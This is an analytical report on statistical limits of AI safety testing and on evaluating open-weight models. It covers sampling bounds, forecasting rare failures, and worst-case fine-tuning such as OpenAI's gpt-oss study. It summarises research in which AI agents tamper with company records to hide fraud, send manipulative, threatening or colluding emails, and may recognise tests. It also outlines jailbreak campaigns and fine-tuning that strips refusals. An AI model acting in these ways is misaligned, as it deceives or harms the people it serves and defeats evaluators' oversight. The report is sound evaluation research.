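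How much testing the regulator should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose she thinks releasing an unsafe version is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and she starts from even odds that the version is safe. By Kaur's formula, she should require 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

At some point this requires more trials than a tester can run. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 trials and finds that if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no failures can't halve the regulator's odds that the model fails at that rate. This threshold depends on some debatable choices. It rises to about 4.6 in 100,000 if the regulator wants her odds to fall tenfold, and drops to about 0.7 in 100,000 if she compares the worrying rate with zero instead of with half that rate. These shifts are modest,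 and with 100,000 trials, prompt-by-prompt testing still seems to reach its limit somewhere around one failure in 100,000.

The firm can get more evidence from a better test as well as from more prompts. The *sensitivity* of a test is the probability that it identifies an unsafe model as unsafe. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe version in 90% of its campaigns and would report a failure in an acceptable version in 10% of them. If the team attacks a version and finds no failure, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the odds that the version is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To match that single campaign at a failure rate of 0.1%, the firm would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But if the team would also report a failure in 85% of acceptable versions, finding none would reduce the odds by only a third. Kaur invented these percentages to show that a test's ability to distinguish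 safe models from unsafe ones matters more than its size.

The firm has to measure its test's sensitivity. It could make one version deliberately dangerous, hide it among the others, and count how often its own experts find it. FAR.AI's search included a rough check of this kind, since the same attacks broke two other models. However, a planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one. And if real versions recognise tests and the planted one doesn't, the firm will overestimate the test's sensitivity.

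### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers had reached a similar limit by 1993, when Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing cannot show the very low failure rates people want from safety-critical software. Suppose a flight-control program may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

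A clean record also predicts less about the future than people tend to expect. Suppose that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $n$ trials will also be clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

which is barely more than a half. If a service then handles a thousand times as many requests as its testers tried, the chance that it gets through them all without a failure is about 1 in 1,000. A tester may have good reasons for starting out more optimistic, such as knowing how the software works. But then those reasons are carrying much of the argument, and she should state them.

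AI testers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a trial may take seconds. The 300,000 clean trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 are feasible if a computer can score the answers. The company's claim is harder to test because a person has to follow the version's instructions on the practice network. If each trial takes an hour, one tester will need about 18 months to run 3,000 trials on one of the 400 versions.

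### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Scoring each prompt as a pass or a fail throws away information. A model might refuse two prompts when each is tried once, even though one would get a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

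They call the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Most prompts have a tiny one, and the risk lies mainly in the few with the highest. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Using a branch of statistics that deals with extremes, such as the highest flood in a century, they argue that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}.$$

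The tester estimates $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in her test set. Suppose the top prompt in 100 elicits the failure 0.03% of the time, so $-\ln Q$ is about 8, and the top prompt in 1,000 does so 2% of the time, so $-\ln Q$ is about 4. Each tenfold increase in prompts has halved $-\ln Q$. If that continues, the top prompt in 10,000 will work about 14% of the time and the top prompt in 100,000 about 37%. A tester who tried each of her 1,000 prompts once would very probably see no failures, but with 100,000 prompts she would almost certainly see at least one.

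In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to predict how effective the worst one would be among as many as 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. About a third of these forecasts were too low, understating the risk, but a simpler method that extrapolated from average prompts was too low 72% of the time.

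To save time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is only a stand-in for useful help. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers instead and correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also tried the method without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business uses to make a model a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. This test is closer to the situation of the company, which has many customers, but a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do.

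The longest extrapolation in the study covered a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the method would work for billions of queries, but they couldn't run that many to check. They also assumed that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

OpenAI tried a more direct approach before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It took a sample of real conversations with the previous model and replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model. An automated grader then counted violations of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI predicted, for example, about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. To check this replay procedure, it ran the previous model on that model's own conversations and compared the results with the observed violation rates. The typical error was only a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. This check measures how well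 the replay works, not how well OpenAI predicts a new model's behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts from its previous system card because it had changed the procedure too much since then.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

All these calculations assume that the prompts come from a fixed source, and the rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. An attacker violates both assumptions by reading each refusal, changing whatever seems to have caused it, and trying again.

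Suppose one task in the firm's bank of 10,000 makes the clinics' version fail every time. The failure rate on random draws is 1 in 10,000, well within the company's limit. If an attacker discovers that task, this rate doesn't change and the company's claim is still true, but the version fails every time he uses the task. He may also post the task online for others to use.

The attacker doesn't need a prompt that always works. By the rule of three, a prompt that is refused 99% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Jones and colleagues similarly found that the overall chance of a harmful answer can be high even when no single prompt works often. The company monitors accounts to try to stop such repeated attempts.

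Testers who behave like attackers have the same counting problem. If an expert runs a campaign of 100 prompts, basing each on the response to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent second trial would need another expert, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. So a thorough search by skilled people yields very few trials. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next similar campaign succeeds is 26%.

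Reporting how much effort an attack takes is often more useful. AISI reports hours of expert time. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the two models that withstood its attacks. These figures can fall suddenly. AISI's 10-minute attack was so quick because the weakness was already public, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

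The company could therefore add a sentence to its claim: "Three expert teams, working separately for 200 hours each with the same access as a customer, found no universal jailbreak for the law firm's version." The regulator can compare those 200 hours with the time she thinks a criminal gang would spend.

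## From the models tested to the whole class

Once three expert teams have failed to break the law firm's version, the regulator can worry less about it. But the company's claim covers 399 others, and she has to decide how many of them the outside firm must also test.

### Drawing 20 versions out of 400

Suppose the firm draws 20 of the 400 versions at random and finds that all 20 are safe. Assume for the moment that its test is never wrong. If a fraction $p$ of a very large class is unsafe, the chance that 20 random draws miss every unsafe member is $(1-p)^{20}$. As with the rule of three, the firm looks for the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

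$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

Up to about 14% of a large class could be unsafe, at 95% confidence, even though no version in the sample was unsafe. In a class of only 400 versions, the sample is a noticeable part of the whole, so the exact limit is slightly lower, at 54 unsafe versions, or 13.5%.

That is a poor result for a company that wants to claim that no version is unsafe. A small sample can rule out a common fault, such as one most versions inherit from the base model, but it will usually miss a fault found in only one or two versions.

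| Unsafe versions among the 400 | Versions to test for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 103 |
| 2 | 311 |
| 1 | 380 |

The last row is the easiest to check. If only one of the 400 versions is unsafe, $n$ random tests include it with probability $n/400$, so a 95% chance of including it requires 380 tests. Testing the remaining 20 versions would then take little extra work.

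The regulator should make the draw herself, after the company hands over its list of hashes. Otherwise the company could take special care over the versions it expects her to pick. Because the randomness comes from her draw, the calculation requires no assumption about how similar the versions are.

She could also choose the versions she suspects most, starting with the game studio's, since its users discuss network code all day. This is often a better way to find a failure than random sampling, but the 14% figure holds only for random samples. Knowing more about the versions can also improve the sample. Suppose the company could prove that they fall into ten groups of 40, each wholly safe or wholly unsafe. If one group is unsafe, a random sample of 20 misses it about 12% of the time, while a sample with two versions from each group always includes versions from it.

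### When the test can miss an unsafe version

Real tests do make mistakes. If a test has sensitivity $s$ and exactly one of the 400 versions is unsafe, the chance of finding it after testing $n$ versions is

$$s \times \frac{n}{400}.$$

If the test's sensitivity is 80%, testing half the versions gives a 40% chance of finding the unsafe one. A full *census*, in which the firm tests every version, raises that chance to 80%. If ten versions are unsafe and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all ten in one census is 11%. The bound from the small sample also worsens, from 14% to about 17%.

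The firm could run the census twice. If the two tests were independent and each had 80% sensitivity, together they would catch an unsafe version 96% of the time. But a version that passed the first test because it recognised the practice network will probably recognise it again, in which case the second test adds almost nothing. A second test by a different team with a different set-up is more useful than a repeat of the first.

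False alarms matter as well. If the test wrongly flags 1% of safe versions, a census will flag about four of them, and the unsafe version may be one of five flagged versions. The company then needs a slower, more careful test for those five. If it just explains the results away, it could easily dismiss the unsafe version too.

### One bound for all 400 versions

So far, each version has counted as either safe or unsafe. The company's rewritten claim instead allows each version a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the company runs 10,000 trials on every version, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of any single version with no failures is about 0.0003.

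The firm can't just repeat that statement for each of the 400 versions, because it accepts a 5% risk of being misled each time. If all 400 had a true failure rate slightly above 0.0003, about 20 would still be expected to show no failures in testing.

It needs a limit $\varepsilon$ that is high enough to make even one such mistake unlikely. Call a version *misleading* if its true failure rate is above $\varepsilon$ but it gets through all $n$ trials without a failure. The chance of this for one version is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The *union bound* is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. For $K$ versions, the chance that any of them is misleading is therefore at most $Ke^{-\varepsilon n}$. If the firm will accept a total risk of $\delta$, it sets $Ke^{-\varepsilon n}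 = \delta$ and gets

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n} = \frac{\ln 400 + \ln 20}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0009.$$

With 95% confidence, every version with a clean record has a failure rate below about 0.0009, which is just inside the company's limit. Going from one version to 400 only triples the bound, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the class size. For a million versions, it would be only about 0.0017. However, $K$ has to include every version the firm tested, even those the company later repaired or dropped.

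The company could claim the lower bound of 0.0003 for all 400 versions if it agreed in advance to give up the entire claim should any version fail even once. A false claim would then survive only if a version with a failure rate above 0.0003 got through its own 10,000 trials without failing, and the chance of that is below 5% however many other versions there are. Few companies would accept these terms, since one failure in four million trials would end the claim. A company that wants to remove the versions that fail and keep its claim about the rest has to use the higher bound.

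The 400 versions have a common ancestor, so their results are not independent, but the union bound still holds. If two versions each have a 1% chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one is misleading is 2% when they are never misleading together and 1% when they always are, as with identical copies answering identical prompts. Overlap can make the sum of the chances too high but never too low, so resemblance between versions can only make the bound more cautious than necessary. The bound requires only that the trials on each version are independent draws from the task bank.

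The firm could therefore reuse the same 10,000 draws for every version, but fresh draws for each version would be more likely to catch a failure that all the versions share. Suppose one task in a bank of 10,000 makes all 400 versions fail every time. If the firm draws 10,000 tasks with replacement and reuses them, it has about a 37% chance of missing that task, and all 400 versions would then have clean records. If it makes fresh draws for each version, it is practically certain to draw the task at least once.

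To support a limit of exactly 1 in 1,000, the firm needs 8,983 clean trials per version, or about 3.6 million in total. If each trial took a person an hour, all of them would take about 1,800 years of work, so a computer would have to run and score them.

### Uniform convergence

The bound of 0.0009 applies to clean records. Learning theory, the mathematics of when results on a sample carry over to new cases, has a more general bound that also covers models with some failures. It relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, the tested error rate is close to the true one for every model in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define the uniform convergence bound as the smallest gap between the two rates that, with a chosen probability, no model in the class exceeds.

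For a class of $K$ models and $n$ independent trials, the following holds for every model in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{true failure rate} \le \text{tested failure rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This limits the gap in the direction that matters for safety, where a model is worse than it looked. A limit in both directions replaces $1/\delta$ with $2/\delta$. With 400 versions, 10,000 trials and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.021, so a version that failed 50 times in 10,000 trials, or 0.5%, has a true failure rate below 2.6%. The 0.021 limit is much looser than 0.0009 because the formula also covers failure rates near one half, where results vary most by chance. Halving the gap takes four times as many trials.

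The class has to be fixed before anyone sees the test results. Suppose the company's engineers study the failures and fine-tune a version until it passes the same 10,000 tasks. They have picked one model from all those that fine-tuning could have produced, and $K$ has to count all of them. If a model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, there are $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The square root would drop below 1 only after about 5.5 billion trials, and until then the formula guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 100%. It is much simpler in practice to test the repaired version on new tasks that the engineers have never seen.

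Mathematicians often treat weights as real numbers, which makes the class infinite, so they need a different measure of its size. The usual one is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For models that give one of two answers, it is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some model in the class produces each possible combination of answers. Filters that block any message longer than some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, even though there are infinitely many possible cutoffs, because no cutoff can block the shorter of two messages and let the longer one through. The VC dimension replaces $\ln K$ in the bound, apart from some constants and logarithms.

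For neural networks, this measure is usually far too large to be useful. Nagarajan and Kolter quote a bound that grows with the number of layers times the width of each layer, divided by the square root of the number of training examples. They trained networks with five layers, each 1,024 units wide, to recognise handwritten digits. With 60,000 examples, the bound is about 21, ignoring a constant factor, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

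Researchers tried to get smaller bounds by considering only the kinds of network that training tends to produce. Nagarajan and Kolter found that some of these bounds actually got worse with more data. In their main experiment, ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of almost five. (The bounds behaved better when training processed more examples at a time.)

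They then proved that no such refinement can succeed in some settings. They considered only models that the training method actually produces and whose true error is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Even for these models, the best two-sided bound was at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is nearly useless. This is because, for a typical data set, one of these models is right almost everywhere but wrong on nearly all of that particular data. Their proof covers specific examples, and they say that uniform convergence may still work when training explicitly penalizes complexity.

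Later work got informative bounds for language models by using how far a model can be compressed. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of the formula above that gives each model its own share of the permitted risk. Equal shares give the same $\ln K$ term as before. If simpler models get larger shares, the length of the model's compressed file replaces $\ln K$, so a model that compresses well gets a tighter bound.

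Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, reported the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, the largest of which had nearly a billion weights. To get these bounds, they had to compress the models severely. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, point out that such compressed models write poor text. They treated tokens (words or pieces of words) as data points instead of whole documents, which let them compress models less and extend the bounds to Llama 2, with 70 billion weights.

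Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. On its training data, a model might be as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Their guarantee for new text would correspond to a choice among about 45. That is loose, but much better than guessing among 50,000, and the guarantee improves as models grow.

All of these results concern predicting the next token of ordinary text, averaged over many tokens. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounds on the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant. A model can predict text very well and still explain how to break into a network.

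Even a bound on exactly the right harm would limit only each model's average harm over prompts from the stated distribution. The bound is "uniform" because it holds for every model, but a rare task could still break all 400 versions every time. To cover the worst input as well, the company would need a proof about the models themselves, like those researchers have for some restricted sets of weights.

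### How alike models are

Neither a random draw from a fixed list nor the union bound requires the models to be independent. Independence matters when people generalize from models they didn't draw at random, for example by arguing that a kind of model is safe because the last 20 were fine. Twenty models built in much the same way may amount to only one or two pieces of evidence. The correction from survey research that Kaur applies to related prompts works here too. If the safety results of 20 models correlate at 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as two independent results.

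Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture.

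These were quiz questions, and some of the agreement may come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. Shared mistakes in quizzes don't establish that models share dangerous behaviour, but they do matter for scoring, because a firm with millions of trials will probably use another model to score them. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. If the firm's judge makes the same mistake as the company's base model, it could miss that failure in all 400 versions.

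In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about safety. They started with 75 small base models, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, differing only in the order of the safety-training examples, for a total of 150 models. For each model, they measured how often it failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get round its safety training.

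Pairs of models made from the same base model failed on almost the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for separate training runs on the same data and to 0.779 for runs on different data. Sharing a base model thus mattered much more than sharing training data. This suggests that the company's 400 versions share many weak points, although their correlation is probably lower than 0.984 because each customer's version was trained on different data.

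A high correlation doesn't mean that the versions are equally safe. If one version failed half as often as another on every prompt, their failure rates would correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues attributed about 49% of the variation in models' overall failure rates to the training data, 32% to the base model and 19% to the order of examples in the later training. These shares are uncertain (the first could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), but even changing the order of examples seems to make some difference.

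Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a similar effect. They fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. In the most extreme case, the models complied with between 73% and 82% of a set of unsafe requests. Some of that spread came from randomness in the answers, because a single model's score also changed when the researchers repeated the test. The company therefore can't test the model from one fine-tuning run and assume that a model from another run on the same data has the same failure rate.

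Models from different developers can behave very differently. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 13 models from six developers in the same simulation, in which a fictional founder who is closing his company asks an AI agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In 20 runs each, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records every time and Grok 4.3 did so 19 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Someone who had tested only the last two might have concluded that current models don't tamper with records in this situation.

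Either of the two models with clean results could still tamper with records up to 14% of the time, because the calculation for 20 safe versions also applies to 20 clean runs. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario largely by trying it on two particular models, and they warn that a low rate in another model may just mean they didn't find the set-up that would make it misbehave.

Models can also affect each other in use. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, had AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and examined the 2,583 emails they exchanged. About 13% contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. The odds that an agent would send another agent such an email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from that agent.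 The researchers don't claim that one email caused the other, but testing each version alone could easily miss an effect like this. If the law firm's version will negotiate with the game studio's, the firm should test them together.

### Versions that nobody has built yet

If the company makes version 401 in November, the 14% figure doesn't cover it, because the regulator's sample had no chance of including it.

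The company can still make a limited argument if version 401 comes from exactly the same process as the first 400 and was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. The first 400 versions can be safe and the last one unsafe only if exactly one of the 401 is unsafe and it comes last. A single unsafe version is equally likely to be in any position, so before testing begins, the chance of this outcome is at most 1 in 401. This holds no matter how closely the versions resemble each other.

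The same argument gives much less assurance about the next 400 versions. If exactly one of 800 is unsafe, it is as likely to be in the second half as in the first. So the chance that the first 400 are all safe and the next 400 include an unsafe one can be as high as 50%.

Later versions usually differ from earlier ones because new customers bring different data and the company may replace its base model. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a new base model would have noticeably different weak points even if it were trained on the same data.

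Knowing who developed a model doesn't help much in predicting its behavior either. Li and colleagues tested 13 models, whose rates of bad emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. The averages for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all between 11% and 15%, but the typical spread within a developer's models was more than four times the spread between developers. Some of this variation is due to chance. One model sent only 21 emails, so chance alone could move its rate by about seven percentage points. Still, a regulator who knew the rates of a developer's earlier models would have had little idea what to expect from the next.

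In Lynch and colleagues' fraud scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tampered with records in 2 of 20 runs and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 8 of 20. Twenty runs are too few to be sure that the rate rose, but extending the older model's result to the newer one would have been risky.

If the company publishes its base model's weights, a criminal could train a version on data chosen to make it dangerous. Even 1,000 safe public derivatives would not let the regulator put an upper limit on how dangerous that version could be.

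## Claims about every modified version of one model

If the company publishes its base model's weights, anyone can download them, fine-tune the model and share the result. The company can't recall the weights, and it will never learn about most of the versions people make.

Taken literally, the class "every model that anyone makes by modifying this one" is too broad. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so someone with enough data and computing power could turn the base model into any other model of the same size and architecture. A claim about all derivatives would then cover every possible setting of the weights, and the company's own training would have no bearing on whether it was true. The claim therefore needs a limit on how much work the modifier puts in. "Nobody can make a dangerous version for less than a million dollars" is at least a claim about this particular model, because its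 truth depends on how close the model already is to being dangerous.

Tests of a model as released do little to support a claim about every modified version of it. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker can train the refusals away. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, measures the difference between what a model refuses to do and what it can do without its safeguards. In tests on Llama-3 models, the dangerous capabilities that appeared once the safeguards were removed increased with model size.

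### Building the most dangerous version

Alternatively, the evaluator can test a worst-case member, the most dangerous version they can build, and infer that nobody with the same resources will make a much worse one.

The inference is easier to check when written out. Let $d(v)$ be the share of the outside firm's break-in tasks that version $v$ can complete. (A failure rate is no longer the right measure, because this version will never refuse.) Let $V_B$ be the set of versions that an attacker with budget $B$ could make, and let $v^*$ be the worst version the firm managed to build. The firm needs some number $s$, a margin for everything it failed to think of, such that

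$$d(v) \le d(v^*) + s \quad \text{for every } v \text{ in } V_B.$$

If $d(v^*) + s$ is below the level the regulator considers dangerous, so is $d(v)$ for every version $v$ in $V_B$. Suppose she sets that level at 50% of the tasks and the firm's version completes 20%. The claim is then true unless an attacker can beat the firm by at least 30 percentage points.

The budget $B$ has to include data and expertise as well as computing, and it has to cover people who build on each other's work. In its review of OpenAI's study, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model at great expense and then publishes the result. A criminal who downloads that version starts from where the start-up stopped. METR was not asked to consider this case, which fell outside OpenAI's assumptions. A fixed budget also buys more over time. If the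 cost of a given training run halved every two years, a million-dollar attack would cost $250,000 after four years, and the model file would still be in circulation.

The margin $s$ depends on how the firm's skill compares with the attacker's, which the firm cannot measure directly. It can try several methods and see whether the later ones still add anything. If they don't, this is some evidence that $s$ is small, though only for the kinds of methods it tried.

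Finally, the formula requires that versions can be ranked by danger. They can be ranked on a single task bank, because each version gets a score. But the version that is best at hacking may not be the best at biology, so each harm needs its own worst-case version.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They didn't attempt this for AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the danger level and that fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

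They simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. They used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match.

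One round of training cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. For biology, the researchers also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some that involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text.

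They compared the biology version with experts and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about stages of creating a threat | about 20% | Better | Worse |
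| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80% | Worse | Better by one point |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Worse |

The 80% expert score is the score of the experts' most common answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, that every model tested beat that score, and that o3 scored highest. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final copy of gpt-oss, so their figures differ slightly from the card's.

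The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the model's score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and according to the card it was 3 percentage points below o3's. On five simulated networks, which require a chain of steps, no model completed any scenario unaided. More training on hacking puzzles didn't fix the fine-tuned model's general faults: it misjudged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

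The researchers then tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity score, such as training on successful examples from a stronger model and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for weaknesses, but would be conspicuous on a live network.

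OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that fine-tuning had not brought gpt-oss-120b to High in either area. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three other open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned those three for harm, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

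Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument from small additions. If each developer shows only that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a series of releases can still reach a dangerous level through small increases. A claim about derivatives therefore needs a fixed limit on danger as well as a comparison with earlier models.

The study's limitations all make $s$ larger. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and an attacker could try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The last limitation may matter least, because there may have been little missing knowledge to restore. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction.

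### What the outside reviewers said

METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang carried out an outside review of the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. One result was a new test based on laboratory procedures that are not available online. SecureBio also ran its own tests, in which the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but answered less reliably and in less depth than o3.

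METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for its published statement. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

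The one METR request that OpenAI partly addressed, for clear criteria for rating a model High, is the most important for judging the claim. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" decision, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. Without those thresholds, outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests but can't tell how far below the danger level it was. The margin may have been small, since METR describes o3 as close to High, and o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests in use at the time. In the formula's terms, OpenAI published $d(v^*)$ but not the level it had to stay below, so outsiders can't tell how large $s$ could be before the conclusion failed.

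### Releases since then

Other developers do not routinely use the full method. A month after OpenAI's study, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) assessed an open-weight coding model from Meta and found that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present. The assessment left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Limiting the attacker in this way is legitimate, but it makes the claim much weaker, since one expert can fine-tune the model and share the result with non-experts.

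*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines partly repeated OpenAI's method on Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models released in 2026. The company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. These versions were no more useful for harm than existing open models. The post reports no further training to improve their biology or hacking skills, so the result covers an attacker who removes the refusals but not one who also teaches the model new skills. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

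In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a home computer. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, published on Meta's Hugging Face account, meta-models, reports biology and chemistry tests but no adversarial fine-tuning. On one virology test, Muse Glimmer scored 37%, against 48% for Kimi K3, a larger open model. The card rates Muse Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control risks as "moderate or lower" because it is broadly weaker than another Meta model with the same rating. That may well be right for the model as released, but fine-tuning can make a weaker model better at a task than a stronger model that hasn't been fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't establish what modified versions can do.

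### Making safety survive modification

A developer would need a smaller margin for clever attackers if fine-tuning could not easily restore a dangerous ability. Attempts to make models resistant in this way have a poor record. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps (updates of the weights), and often fewer. It cites two re-tests of TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. In both, TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

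These techniques adjust a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning it, by filtering out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filter first flagged documents containing listed terms. In one variant, a small language model then examined those documents so that harmless biology could stay. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

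They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier techniques had withstood. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. By contrast, a technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, quickly stopped working under the same harmless training, so a customer could remove that kind of safeguard by accident.

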